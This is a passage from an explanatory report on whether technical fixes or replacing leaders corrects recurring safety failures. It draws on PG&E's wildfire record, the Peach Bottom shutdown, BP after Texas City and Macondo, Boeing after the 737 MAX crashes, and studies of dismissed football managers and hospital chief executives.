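| 2019 | 896 | 116 | 2 |
| 2020 | 957 | 151 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1,382 | 132 | 3 |
| 2022 | 983 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 801 | 64 | 1 |
| 2024 | 1,011 | 95 | 2 |
| 2025 | 879 | 58 | 0 |

Fires in the high-threat districts have become less common. Between 2023 and 2025, fires started by PG&E's equipment did not kill or injure anyone or destroy any buildings. But the number of large fires is a poor guide to harm. It fell from 16 in 2017 to two in 2018, yet one of those two was the Camp Fire, the deadliest wildfire in California's history.

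PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) attributes the recent improvement mainly to switching off power, not to long-term projects such as burying lines. The company now sets many lines to cut out within a tenth of a second of a fault, and turns some off in advance when strong winds are forecast. According to Filsinger, the fast cut-outs reduced ignitions by 65 per cent.

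This has led to longer outages for customers. The average customer lost power for 96 minutes in 2015 and 276 minutes in 2024, though PG&E had also moved money from reliability projects to fire prevention, which may have contributed to the increase. The average fell to 224 minutes in 2025, still in the worst quarter of American utilities.

The fast cut-outs may also be hiding equipment that is getting worse. Failing poles caused 823 outages in 2020 and 2,903 in 2025, while the ignitions they caused fell from 80 in 2018 to six in 2025. Filsinger is still investigating why the two figures moved in opposite directions. Plausibly, more poles are failing, but the power goes off before they can start a fire. If so, PG&E has added a good barrier against fires but has not removed the latent condition, its deteriorating poles.

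PG&E's maintenance records support the same conclusion. One of the ignitions in 2025 involved a clamp that workers had installed incorrectly. PG&E had recorded the fault in June 2021 and set a repair deadline of June 2022. Inspectors looked at the clamp again in 2022, 2023 and 2024, saw no change and left the repair open until the clamp failed. PG&E also spent about $43,000 of the $6.9 million authorised for replacing substation batteries before they failed, while its emergency replacements of substation equipment in 2023 and 2024 cost twice the approved amount. The company still seems to wait for equipment to break in its substations, where breakdowns start few fires.

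### Supervision and new leaders at the same time

PG&E's parent company has had five permanent chief executives since the San Bruno explosion. Peter Darbee left in 2011, Anthony Earley stepped down in 2017, Geisha Williams left two months after the Camp Fire, and Bill Johnson stayed for little more than a year. Patti Poppe took over in January 2021. The company replaced most of its board in 2019 and again in 2020, when it came out of bankruptcy.

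This makes the effect of supervision very hard to isolate. Within 13 months of Poppe's arrival, the CPUC imposed Step 1, PG&E introduced the fast cut-outs, the probation ended and Filsinger started work. When the CPUC first proposed Step 1, Poppe told investors "frankly, we welcome it", according to Utility Dive. A less willing chief executive might have achieved much less with the same plan, or Poppe might have struggled to win the argument for spending without it.

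The timing suggests that neither Poppe nor Step 1 explains the whole improvement. PG&E's weather-adjusted ignition rate fell steadily from 2017 to 2022, so the decline began about four years before either. The rate has been roughly flat since 2022. Some of the early fall would probably have happened anyway, because 2017 was an exceptionally bad year.

Other utilities could provide a comparison, since they have the same climate and regulator but different leaders. Southern California Edison reported 135 ignitions in 2024, up from 86 in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2025). PG&E's ignitions also rose that year, by 26 per cent, so conditions across the state may explain part of both increases. State and county investigators concluded that Edison's equipment started the Eaton fire in January 2025, which killed 19 people (Los Angeles Times, *Edison tower caused deadly Eaton fire that devastated Altadena,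 long-awaited investigation finds*, 2026). PG&E had a better year, but one disaster at another company is not enough to show that PG&E's supervision made the difference.

Fast cut-outs are much easier to evaluate. Engineers can compare lines that have them with similar lines that don't, on days with the same weather. A chief executive or a regulator affects every line at once, so the only available comparisons are with earlier years or other companies.

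The turnover may itself have done harm. In November 2021 the court's monitor said one of PG&E's main challenges was keeping a core leadership team after "near constant turnover in recent years". The company replaced its chief risk officer in September 2025 and reorganised seven senior posts in January 2026.

### Checking that a correction worked

Checking a correction properly starts with a test by somebody who did not make it. PG&E's *Safety and Operational Metrics Report* (2026) shows that the company met all 32 of its safety and reliability targets for 2025. But PG&E proposes the targets itself, at levels meant to mark insufficient progress or poor performance, so meeting them is a low standard. Filsinger audited the figures in 2025 and found significant errors in several, including the counts of missed patrols and inspections. PG&E planned to correct those counts for 2022 and 2023 but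 not for 2021.

Field checks are harder to get wrong. Filsinger looked at 400 structures with open repairs, deliberately choosing many old ones, and referred 19 to PG&E. The company raised the priority of five, all first reported between 2019 and 2021.

The people responsible should also say in advance how long they will watch for a recurrence and what would count as one. Otherwise, managers can declare success after the first month without an incident. To end Step 5, for example, PG&E would have to comply with its targets for 18 months.

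A period without incidents only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of trials. Suppose the terminal tests its new valve 30 times and it closes every time. If the tests are independent and the chance of failure on each is *p*, the chance of 30 successes is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. So 30 successes still allow a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The trials also have to be comparable with real use, since tests of a clean valve in July are weak evidence of how a dirty one will perform in January.

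For disasters, the limit stays too high for waiting to be a useful check. PG&E went three years without a fire that destroyed a building. Three trials are too few for the shortcut, but the full formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent on the yearly chance of such a fire. Bringing that limit down to 10 per cent would take about 30 years without one.

The absence of large fires in 2025 is similarly weak evidence. From 2018 to 2024, 12 of the 792 fires that spread over a metre in high-threat districts reached 100 acres, or about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, there is about a 41 per cent chance that none of 58 fires would reach 100 acres. The fall in the number of small fires is better evidence because they are frequent enough to show a change. For the same reason, a company should track precursors, such as ignitions in dangerous weather or overdue repairs.

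An organisation that corrects a fault should also look for the same cause elsewhere. After San Bruno, PG&E could have asked which other old equipment it was judging by unreliable records or unsuitable inspections, and its transmission towers would have been an obvious place to look. It now does some of this routinely. In 21 of the 39 recent ignition investigations that Filsinger reviewed, PG&E's technical staff had examined the root cause and whether the same fault might exist elsewhere.

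### Repairs that ended a series

Some technical fixes have ended a series of accidents. Rasmussen's argument that fixing one cause leaves another to trigger the accident later is still a serious objection to them, and it fits PG&E well, where burst pipes were followed by forest fires.

In 1991 and 1994, two Boeing 737s suddenly rolled and crashed, killing everyone on board, and in 1996 the crew of a third barely regained control. American investigators concluded that a valve in the rudder's power unit could jam and move the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. Boeing redesigned the system, regulators required airlines to install the new one, and the incidents stopped. This did not require reforming the company, although finding the fault took most of a decade.

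In 1985, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave a patient a massive overdose. The manufacturer guessed that a small switch was to blame, modified it and announced a great improvement in safety. The overdoses continued because the main faults were in the software. They ended after the manufacturer corrected the software and added hardware that could cut off the beam independently of it.

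The rudder repair worked because the same valve caused every accident. The Therac-25's hardware safeguards worked because they prevented harm without anyone having to predict the next fault. PG&E's fast cut-outs have the same advantage, since they respond to a fallen wire whether a tree or a rotten pole brought it down. To end the series of incidents at the solvent terminal, managers would have to restore the crew of six or install something that contains a spill from any source, such as a wall around the tanks and the loading bay.

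## Replacing the leaders: powers, arguments and two companies

A full inspection crew or a wall around the solvent terminal's tanks would cost money, and head office might refuse to pay. Somebody would then have to decide whether to replace the people who refused. Several bodies have some power to do so, but they need different amounts of proof, and most can't directly remove a chief executive.

### Who can remove a leader

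A board of directors can usually dismiss a chief executive by a simple vote, without proving that they broke a rule. But the directors normally chose the chief executive and approved the budget, and they tend to know little about the plants beyond what executives tell them. In some American companies the chief executive also chairs the board, as Dennis Muilenburg did at Boeing until October 2019, seven months after the second crash of a 737 MAX.

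Shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out, but they can't normally dismiss an executive. In Britain, shareholders can remove a director at any time by a simple majority vote, and holders of 5 per cent of the shares can force the company to hold a meeting. Few shareholders know how many inspections are overdue, so they tend to act only after a disaster. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors over the MAX, and in the settlement the company agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

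Some regulators can act against individuals, and British banking has the most developed rules for this. Since 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank has needed a regulator's approval to appoint a chief executive or a head of risk, and each senior manager has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If something goes wrong in one of those areas, regulators can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system, which had locked many customers out of their accounts. The fine came five years after the failure, when he had already left, so the regime is more useful for settling in advance who is responsible. At the solvent terminal, such a statement would show whether the terminal manager or head office had to make sure the inspection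 crew was large enough.

The NRC licenses reactor operators individually, so it can fine them or take away their licences, but executives don't hold such licences. Since 1991 it has been able to bar anyone from nuclear work for deliberate misconduct, such as lying to inspectors, and it used this power against engineers and managers from Davis-Besse. The power doesn't cover a manager who sets a bad budget in good faith.

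Hospital managers in England face weaker rules. A hospital trust must check that its directors are "fit and proper", and the care regulator can act against a trust that doesn't. But nobody can strike off a manager as the medical regulator can strike off a doctor. A manager who leaves one trust after a scandal can find work at another. In July 2025 the government announced plans to let a regulator bar senior managers for serious misconduct, such as silencing whistleblowers.

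Powers like these are suited to cases where investigators can prove what one person did wrong. Investigators can rarely find such proof in budgets, bonuses and deadlines, so a regulator that has lost confidence in a chief executive usually has to press the board to act. Other companies in the industry can add to that pressure.

### The letter about Peach Bottom

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect one another's plants. INPO reports its findings to each company's chief executive, and in the 1980s its worst grade was a 5. It can't close a reactor or dismiss anybody.

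On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, because operators had been sleeping in the control room. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), managers at every level of the plant knew or should have known. Six General Electric engineers exposed the problem. Philadelphia Electric had placed them on the shifts a few months earlier to make the operators more professional. They told the company's managers what they saw, and when nothing changed they told the NRC.

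The company's first recovery plan put most of the blame on the plant. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, criticised the company's executives at a public meeting in September, and that a spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give. The company's chief operating officer told an industry adviser that the reaction was about what he had expected.

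On 11 January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of the committee that the company's board had set up to oversee its nuclear plants. The letter is public because the company's president, Austin (1988), later sent it to the NRC. Pate listed three years of warnings. The first followed an inspection in December 1984, after which INPO told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that performance was declining. The same problems came back in 1985, 1986 and 1987. Pate wrote that managers were "defensive from the top down" and that the company had removed shift supervisors and the plant manager but had apparently held nobody at headquarters accountable.

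Pate gave one example in detail. Austin, who was also the chief operating officer, had told him that an outside consultant had found the problems to be limited to Peach Bottom. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems originated at headquarters, and that he had made this clear to Austin and Everett weeks before. Pate thought the executives were unable or unwilling to face the problem, but he did not accuse anyone of lying.

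INPO had already briefed the board's committee in August and met its members in December, but no senior executive had left. This time Pate asked for copies of the letter to go to every director, the NRC, the plant's co-owners and the insurer, which had made access to INPO's reports a condition of cover. The insurer and co-owners could make it expensive for the company to ignore the letter, which INPO could not do by itself.

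Austin forwarded it on 29 January. He wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues", but he accepted that senior management was fully responsible. Four days later the company announced his early retirement, which an NRC status report described as a response to the letter. On 7 March, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988), the company announced that Everett would retire after its annual meeting in April. Joseph Paquette returned after two years at another utility to replace both men. Corbin McNeill, on loan from a neighbouring company, took charge of the nuclear plants.

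The letter probably hastened these departures, but the directors had other reasons to act. The NRC had rejected the first recovery plan and was keeping both reactors shut. The company put the cost of the shutdown at $58 million for 1987.

### What the new managers changed

The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988) found considerable progress by that summer. The rating for engineering rose from 2 to 1, the best grade, but the rating for security fell from 2 to 3, the worst. By 1997 the plant was among the better ones. The NRC (1997) rated it "superior" in three of four areas, the same as in the previous assessment, and the NRC (1999) reported that managers had noticed and reversed a slight decline in operators' performance.

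Besides replacing its leaders, the company gave its nuclear plants a separate organisation, hired more operators, retrained the existing ones and put new managers in charge of every shift. NRC inspectors spent 7,393 hours on Peach Bottom in 14 months, roughly the work of three full-time people. Any of this could have improved the ratings, and there was no similar plant under the old executives for comparison.

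An earlier change of managers is more informative. At the end of 1986 two vice presidents responsible for the nuclear plants retired, and the company reorganised the level below Austin and Everett. The NRC closed Peach Bottom three months later, and Austin conceded that the reorganisation had not changed attitudes there, although three months is a short trial. When the company reorganised again in October 1987, Pate wrote that most of the key posts had gone to managers who had been ineffective for years. He also thought that hiring a single outsider to run the nuclear plants would not be enough.

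The company's one good argument for keeping its executives was that they also ran the Limerick plant, which had high ratings, so the fault seemed to lie at Peach Bottom. Pate answered that utilities staff their new plants with their best people, and that every recent new plant opened by an experienced company had done well. Limerick's ratings therefore showed little about headquarters. Pate was right to compare Limerick with its peers, other new plants, instead of with an old one.

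### Why a board might replace its leaders

Chief executives decide how much to spend on maintenance and what earns a bonus. If those decisions caused the incidents, a new chief executive can reverse them. John Browne ran BP when the Texas City refinery exploded. According to Prospect's *An unusual oilman*, he had divided the company into business units dominated by targets and the bonuses for meeting them, and came to believe that 100 people could run all of it. No refinery manager could have undone that structure. The argument for replacing the chief executive fails if the decision came from above. If the solvent terminal's owners demanded the savings that led to cuts in the inspection crew, they would demand them from the next chief executive too.

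People are also slow to condemn their own decisions, whereas a newcomer can call the old budget a mistake without admitting fault. This counts against leaders only if they made or defended the decisions in question and have since seen the evidence and had time to respond. Austin and Everett had three years to respond. The argument doesn't apply to a chief executive who arrived a month before the spill at the terminal and had no earlier decisions to defend.

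Loss of trust is a third reason. A regulator can't check everything, so it relies on what executives tell it. In November 1987, weeks after INPO had given Peach Bottom its lowest grade, Philadelphia Electric's senior managers were telling outside groups that things were going well there. After hearing such claims, a regulator has to verify every later report from the same people, which is slow and expensive. Staff can lose trust too, as the General Electric engineers did when managers ignored them. To find out whether it is the chief executive they distrust, a board can ask staff in confidence what they think would happen if they reported a serious problem. If they mostly fear their own supervisors, a new chief executive would have to change those supervisors' behaviour before staff spoke more freely.

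### Why it might keep them

A dismissal can end an inquiry too early, because it satisfies the public and gives the board something to announce. Philadelphia Electric had already removed its shift superintendents when an INPO manager examined the company's investigation files in December 1987. He found seven inches of interview notes and no written analysis or conclusions. The company had punished people before working out why nearly every operator had behaved in the same way. Scapegoating is most likely when a board acts before investigators have traced the causes, or when everyone who leaves is junior to the person who set the budget. The risk of scapegoating is not a reason to keep a leader after a proper investigation has found a cause in that leader's decisions.

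Replacing people also loses their knowledge. The NRC fined all but the newest of Peach Bottom's operators but let most keep their licences, because it thought their technical knowledge made the reactors safer. A chief executive's knowledge matters less to the daily running of a plant, but a new one may not know which repairs the company has promised or which warnings it has put aside, particularly if nobody wrote them down. The loss is greatest in the middle of a long repair programme, and worse if leaders change repeatedly, as at Texas City, which had nine plant managers in ten years.

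Dekker raises another objection in his work on "just culture", where people can admit mistakes without expecting punishment but still have to account for what they did. If an organisation punishes people after an accident, he argues, others learn to keep quiet about their own errors, and the organisation loses the reports it needs to prevent the next accident. He would ask who has been harmed, what they need and whose job it is to provide it, before asking which rule somebody broke.

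If dismissing a manager makes staff afraid to report faults, the missing reports can cancel out the benefit of a better successor. Suppose the terminal develops 100 faults a year. Under the old manager, staff report 60 and he repairs two-thirds of those, or 40, which leaves 60 in place. His dismissal frightens the staff, who then report only 40. His successor repairs all of them, but 60 faults still remain, so the terminal is no safer.

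Whether reporting falls after a manager is dismissed depends on why staff think it happened. If they think he was dismissed for punishing people who reported faults, they may report more. When the NRC decided not to revoke the Peach Bottom operators' licences, it counted in their favour that they had admitted what they had done.

Finally, a successor may face the same incentives, such as the terminal's cost target and any bonus attached to it. This objection is correct if the board leaves those incentives unchanged, but it doesn't support keeping the old leader, because the board could change both the incentives and the leader.

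### BP after Texas City

BP changed leaders twice in just over three years. In July 2006, Browne won an extension of his term until the end of 2008. This was sixteen months after the Texas City explosion and a few months after a corroded pipeline leaked oil onto the tundra at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska. BP had to close more of its Alaskan wells that summer, and in October federal investigators accused the company of ignoring catastrophic risks at Texas City. In January 2007 Browne announced that he would leave in the middle of the year, according to the timeline in The Independent's *Browne to quit BP 18 months early* (2007).

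Browne left a couple of months earlier than planned, for an unrelated reason. On 1 May a judge let a newspaper publish allegations by a former partner, and Browne admitted lying to the court about how they had met, as the Associated Press' *BP chief executive resigns* (2007) reported. BP appointed his designated successor, Tony Hayward, the same day. The scandal brought the handover forward but did not change the choice of successor, which the board had made when safety was the company's most obvious problem.

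Hayward had run BP's exploration and production business, including the Alaskan pipelines, since 2003. The board thus replaced Browne with the executive directly responsible for one of the two failures. Hayward promised to concentrate on safe and reliable operations, and he also cut jobs and costs.

On 20 April 2010 gas and oil burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, and the well leaked for nearly three months. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists organisational learning, safety indicators, corporate governance and safety culture among its key issues. The Board's report on Texas City covered much the same subjects.

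Both sites had low injury rates before their accidents, and BP's managers had taken comfort from the rate at Texas City. On the day of the Macondo blowout, managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. According to Petroleum News, the presidential commission on the spill looked at Texas City, Prudhoe Bay and Macondo together and concluded that BP had emphasised the safety of individual workers and paid too little attention to the safety of its operations.

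This is fairly good evidence that changing the chief executive had not corrected the weakness by 2010, but much poorer evidence that Hayward's appointment made anything worse. Nobody knows whether BP would have avoided the blowout under Browne or an outsider. The commission also blamed mistakes by Transocean and by Halliburton, which had cemented the well, and wrote that the failures "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry", according to Process Engineering's *US final report* (2011). If the whole industry was drilling with poor safeguards, BP may partly have been unlucky. But bad luck is unlikely to explain all of BP's record, which included three serious failures in five years, in three different businesses.

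One better-documented effect of reorganisation is confusion over authority. BP had recently separated the well's engineers from the staff who ran its operations. According to the commission's chief counsel, the manager in charge of operations at the well emailed his superior three days before the blowout to say he no longer knew what he had the authority to decide. The email doesn't prove that this confusion caused the blowout, but Hayward's successors could learn from it that a new structure causes problems while people are getting used to it.

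*Safety is not proprietary*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, called for a fundamental change in the safety culture of the whole industry, not just BP. Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for the British railways, explains that the commission wanted oil companies to create a body like INPO to police one another. The Peach Bottom letter suggests why this idea appealed to the commission. INPO's inspectors knew the work and could compare one company with all the others, and INPO could put its case to directors without having to prove that anyone had broken a rule.

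Hayward left in October 2010. Bob Dudley, another insider, took over and set up a central safety division with the power to intervene in BP's operations. BP later pleaded guilty to manslaughter and accepted outside monitors. It also sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets, including the Texas City refinery. A company with fewer refineries and wells should have fewer accidents whoever runs it, so a simple count of BP's accidents after 2010 would overstate Dudley's effect on safety.

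### Boeing after the two crashes

Boeing also changed its chief executive twice, but with a regulator's limit on production in between.

| Date | Event | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 and March 2019 | Two 737 MAX 8s crash; regulators ground the aircraft | Dennis Muilenburg |
| December 2019 | The board dismisses Muilenburg | David Calhoun takes over in January |
| November 2020 | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets the MAX fly again with new software | Calhoun |
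| January 2024 | A panel comes off a MAX 9 in flight; the FAA limits production to 38 MAXs a month | Calhoun |
| February 2024 | An expert panel criticises Boeing's safety culture | Calhoun |
| August 2024 | Calhoun leaves | Kelly Ortberg |
| October 2025 | The FAA lets production rise to 42 a month | Ortberg |
| 2026 | Boeing completes an FAA review for 47 a month; the FAA approves the MAX 10 | Ortberg |

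The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The repaired version compares two sensors and can't overpower the pilots. The repair was technical, like the redesign of the older 737's rudder valve, and would have worked whoever ran Boeing.

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, four years before Muilenburg became chief executive, so his responsibility for the design is less simple than the timing of the crashes suggests. But he was in charge when the aircraft entered service and when Boeing kept it flying after the first crash. His successor, Calhoun, had been on the board since 2009 and had chaired it since October 2019, so he shared responsibility for the decisions he was supposed to correct.

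On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Everyone on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel in the factory to repair rivets, and that the aircraft had left without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal. The investigators blamed inadequate training, guidance and supervision by Boeing, and criticised the FAA for not recognising repeated problems with how the company recorded the removal of parts. The missing bolts were unrelated to MCAS, but managers are responsible when their company leaves a known weakness uncorrected.

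The FAA then spent six weeks auditing MAX production at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage. It found many failures to follow manufacturing rules. Boeing failed 33 of the 89 checks on its work, according to a New York Times report that March.

### Four years under Calhoun

The expert panel's review gives the best picture of Boeing under its second chief executive. Congress ordered the review in 2020 because of the crashes, and it was nearly finished when the door panel blew out, so hindsight about that accident can't explain much of what the experts found. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Their report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, describes a "disconnect" over safety between senior managers and everyone else.

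The panel concentrated on the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing loses money when they refuse to approve something. The panel thought Boeing had made retaliation against them harder by reorganising their management, but managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is sent home first when work is short. Many other employees didn't know what the company's safety programme required of them and doubted that it would last. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but didn't measure whether they had understood it.

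Pay had changed less than the company's messages. In 2022 the annual award came to 116 per cent of its target, and product safety accounted for 5 of those percentage points, or about 4 per cent of the award. Calhoun responded to the report by urging all staff "to use their voices to speak up", according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. People who expected a lower ranking for speaking up would have wanted the ranking system changed first.

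These findings count against the idea that removing Muilenburg was enough. They don't show that his removal achieved nothing, because the panel had no similar survey from 2018 for comparison. Calhoun can't take credit for every improvement either, because the board had set up a safety committee in 2019, while Muilenburg was still in charge, and Congress and prosecutors also demanded changes.

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted all of them and is tracking their completion, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

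### Boeing in 2026

Ortberg, who had run a large supplier of aircraft electronics, was the first of these three chief executives to come from outside Boeing. Under him the company has been allowed to build more aircraft, and it completed an FAA review for the increase from 42 to 47 a month, according to CAPA's *Boeing taking 'longer than expected' to stabilise 737 MAX production rate*. The FAA approved the MAX 10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, on 20 October 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing introduced it (KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026)).

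But Boeing has struggled to work reliably at the higher rate. Ortberg said in September that production was at 47 a month but "not stable yet" (CAPA, *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9*, 2026). In October he moved the target of 52 a month to the second half of 2027, and the company said it would miss its goal of 500 deliveries of 737s for the year (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*, 2026). A new production line at Everett, in Washington state, cleared one regulatory hurdle in November, but the FAA still has to complete an audit before the line can deliver aircraft (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

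Ortberg also said that rework in final assembly had improved by 40 per cent since the start of 2025. This measure is useful because workers had taken out the door panel to redo a job, and every such repair is another chance to leave something out. However, the figure comes from the company, and its starting point may make the improvement look larger than it is. A strike had stopped the factory for seven weeks in autumn 2024, and its workers were only just getting back to normal at the start of 2025.

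Even if rework has fallen by that much, Ortberg is only one possible reason. The production limit, imposed seven months before he arrived, took away the reward for rushing. More FAA inspectors were watching the factory. In March 2024, while Calhoun was still chief executive, Boeing announced that safety and quality would determine 60 per cent of the annual bonus for managers in its airliner business. In December 2025 it bought Spirit's fuselage factory, which gave it direct control over a frequent source of defects.

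A few years without an accident would not show that a change of leader had worked. Hayward had run BP for almost three years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and Calhoun had led Boeing for four before the door panel blew out, though the MAX was grounded for part of that time. A month before either accident, a board judging the new leader by his accident record would have considered the change a success.

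Ortberg may have postponed the increase to 52 aircraft a month because he gives more weight to quality than his predecessors did, or because he expected the FAA to refuse it. It will be easier to tell which explanation is right if the FAA stops reviewing each increase, because Boeing would then have to choose for itself between finishing more aircraft and getting the current rate under control.

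## What studies of leadership change have measured

BP and Boeing each had another serious accident after replacing a chief executive, but two companies can't show what usually happens after a change of leader. Researchers have studied hundreds of replacements, mostly of football managers and hospital executives. Before crediting a new leader with an improvement, they have to allow for regression to the mean, which makes almost any dismissal look like a success because results tend to recover after an unusually bad period.

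### A bad year followed by an ordinary one

Suppose 1,000 organisations each average two incidents a year, and chance alone decides how many each has in a particular year. The Poisson formula implies that about 53 will have five or more in any one year, with an average of 5.4 among them. If all 53 boards dismiss their chief executives and the dismissals change nothing, these organisations will still average two incidents the following year, a fall of 63 per cent. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary period to follow an unusually bad one even without any intervention.

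Incidents also tend to fall after a bad year when some organisations really are worse than others. Suppose 500 organisations average one incident a year and another 500 average three. Nearly all of those with five or more incidents in a year will come from the worse group, so a board would be right to suspect a lasting problem. But the average among those with five or more will still fall from 5.7 to about 3.0 the next year, even if no leader is replaced, so a fall like this after dismissals is not evidence that they solved the problem.

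### Fairer comparisons

The most direct way to test whether dismissing leaders improves safety is to compare organisations that did so with organisations that had an equally bad period and kept their leaders. If both groups recover equally, the recovery can't be credited to the dismissals. The weakness of this design is that boards choose whom to dismiss, and a board that kept its chief executive may have known that the incidents were bad luck.

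Researchers can also compare the change at an organisation before and after it replaced its leader with the change at similar organisations over the same years, which removes trends that affect them all. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) studied English public hospitals. Their average rate of bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, fell by about 85 per cent between 2006 and 2013, so almost any chief executive appointed in 2006 could have claimed credit for a large reduction.

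Another design follows leaders who move between hospitals. If a chief executive is unusually good at preventing infections, infections should be lower than expected at both hospitals they run. This design separates the leader's effect from the hospital's, but it covers only people whom a second hospital wanted to hire, which excludes executives whose careers ended in a scandal.

### Football managers

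Sport offers far more data than industry, because clubs often dismiss managers and get a new result every week. In 1964 the sociologists Gamson and Scotch suggested that dismissing a baseball manager was ritual scapegoating, a "convenient, anxiety-reducing act" that people believe will improve results even if it doesn't. The economist van Ours quotes their idea in *Dust in the Wind* (2026) as a possible explanation for his own findings.

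One study covered the top Dutch football league over the seven seasons to 2025, in which clubs replaced 31 managers in mid-season. It measured disappointment by comparing each club's results so far that season, and the quality of the chances it had created and conceded, with bookmakers' expectations. It then looked for a different season in which the same club had been about equally disappointing but had kept its manager, and treated the same point in that season as an imaginary dismissal.

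| Measure | Gain per match after a real replacement | Gain per match after an imaginary one |
|---|---|---|
| Points won | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Points won, allowing for bookmakers' expectations of each match | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Points deserved, judging by the chances on each side | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Points deserved, allowing for bookmakers' expectations | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Clubs that replaced their manager gained 0.21 points a match, which is sizeable in a league where the average is about 1.4, but clubs that kept theirs gained at least as much. None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. On the second measure, the test statistic implies that the effect of replacing a manager was between a loss of 0.33 points a match and a gain of 0.19. Over half a season, the top of that range would be about three points, or one extra win. The study is therefore strong evidence against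 a large average benefit, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

Other studies of sport have mostly had similar results. Van Ours and van Tuijl, in *In-season head-coach dismissals and the performance of professional football teams*, found that teams recovered equally with or without a dismissal over 14 Dutch seasons. *Managerial Succession and Team Effectiveness* found that regression to the mean was the strongest pattern in data on Japanese baseball between 1950 and 1975. Farnell and co-authors reweighted clubs in four countries so that those that kept their coach resembled those that lost one. They found little if any gain from changing coach, though some longer-term benefit was possible if the club did not change again. That last result may be misleading, because a club that is winning has no reason to change coach again.

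Two studies reviewed by van Ours suggest that whether replacing a coach helps depends on why the team's results were bad. In the top English and French leagues, a new coach helped only if the team had been underperforming. In five large European leagues, teams that had been unlucky would have recovered whether or not they dismissed their coach. A safety board has the same reason to find out whether its incidents share a cause before it replaces any leaders.

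A refinery's owners can learn very little from the size of these effects, because the studies measured football results rather than safety. A Dutch football manager picks the team and the tactics, but a technical director usually hires the players, so a manager who arrives in January has to work with the existing squad. The closest industrial parallel is a plant manager whose head office sets the budget, since a chief executive has more power to change things.

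### When a gamble makes sense

Clubs may have a rational reason to dismiss managers even if dismissals don't help on average. Van Ours illustrates this with a simple model in which a manager's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a club gets nothing from a manager whose ability is below some minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.6 and the current manager's ability is known to be 0.55. Newcomers average only 0.5, but each has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the minimum, while the current manager has none, so the club should make the change. If the minimum is only 0.2, a newcomer is worth 0.48 to the club on average, because one in five will fall below the minimum. The club should then keep a manager with an ability of 0.49, even though that is below average.

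By this reasoning, a company should replace leaders who have shown they can't meet the minimum safety standard, as Philadelphia Electric's executives had after three years of warnings. It should be slower to replace mediocre leaders who do meet it. But in the model, all failures are equally bad. That is roughly true of relegation, because a club drops a division whether it finishes one point short or twenty. At a chemical plant, a bad choice of leader can do far more harm than the failure it was meant to prevent, so a company with a serious hazard has less reason to risk an unknown successor.

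### Chief executives of English hospitals

Studies of companies have produced results similar to those from football. Van Ours cites a 2013 review of 91 studies of executive dismissals, 50 of which examined the consequences. The review found no average effect on performance distinguishable from zero. However, such studies usually measure performance by profits or share prices, which can stay high while a company's equipment deteriorates.

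Janke and colleagues' work is more relevant because they measured deaths and infections. They collected data on 469 chief executives of English hospitals between 2000 and 2014. The hospitals had 4,500 employees on average, and their boards could hire and dismiss chief executives much as company boards do. The clinical measures were MRSA infections, emergency readmissions, and deaths within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack, a stroke or a broken hip.

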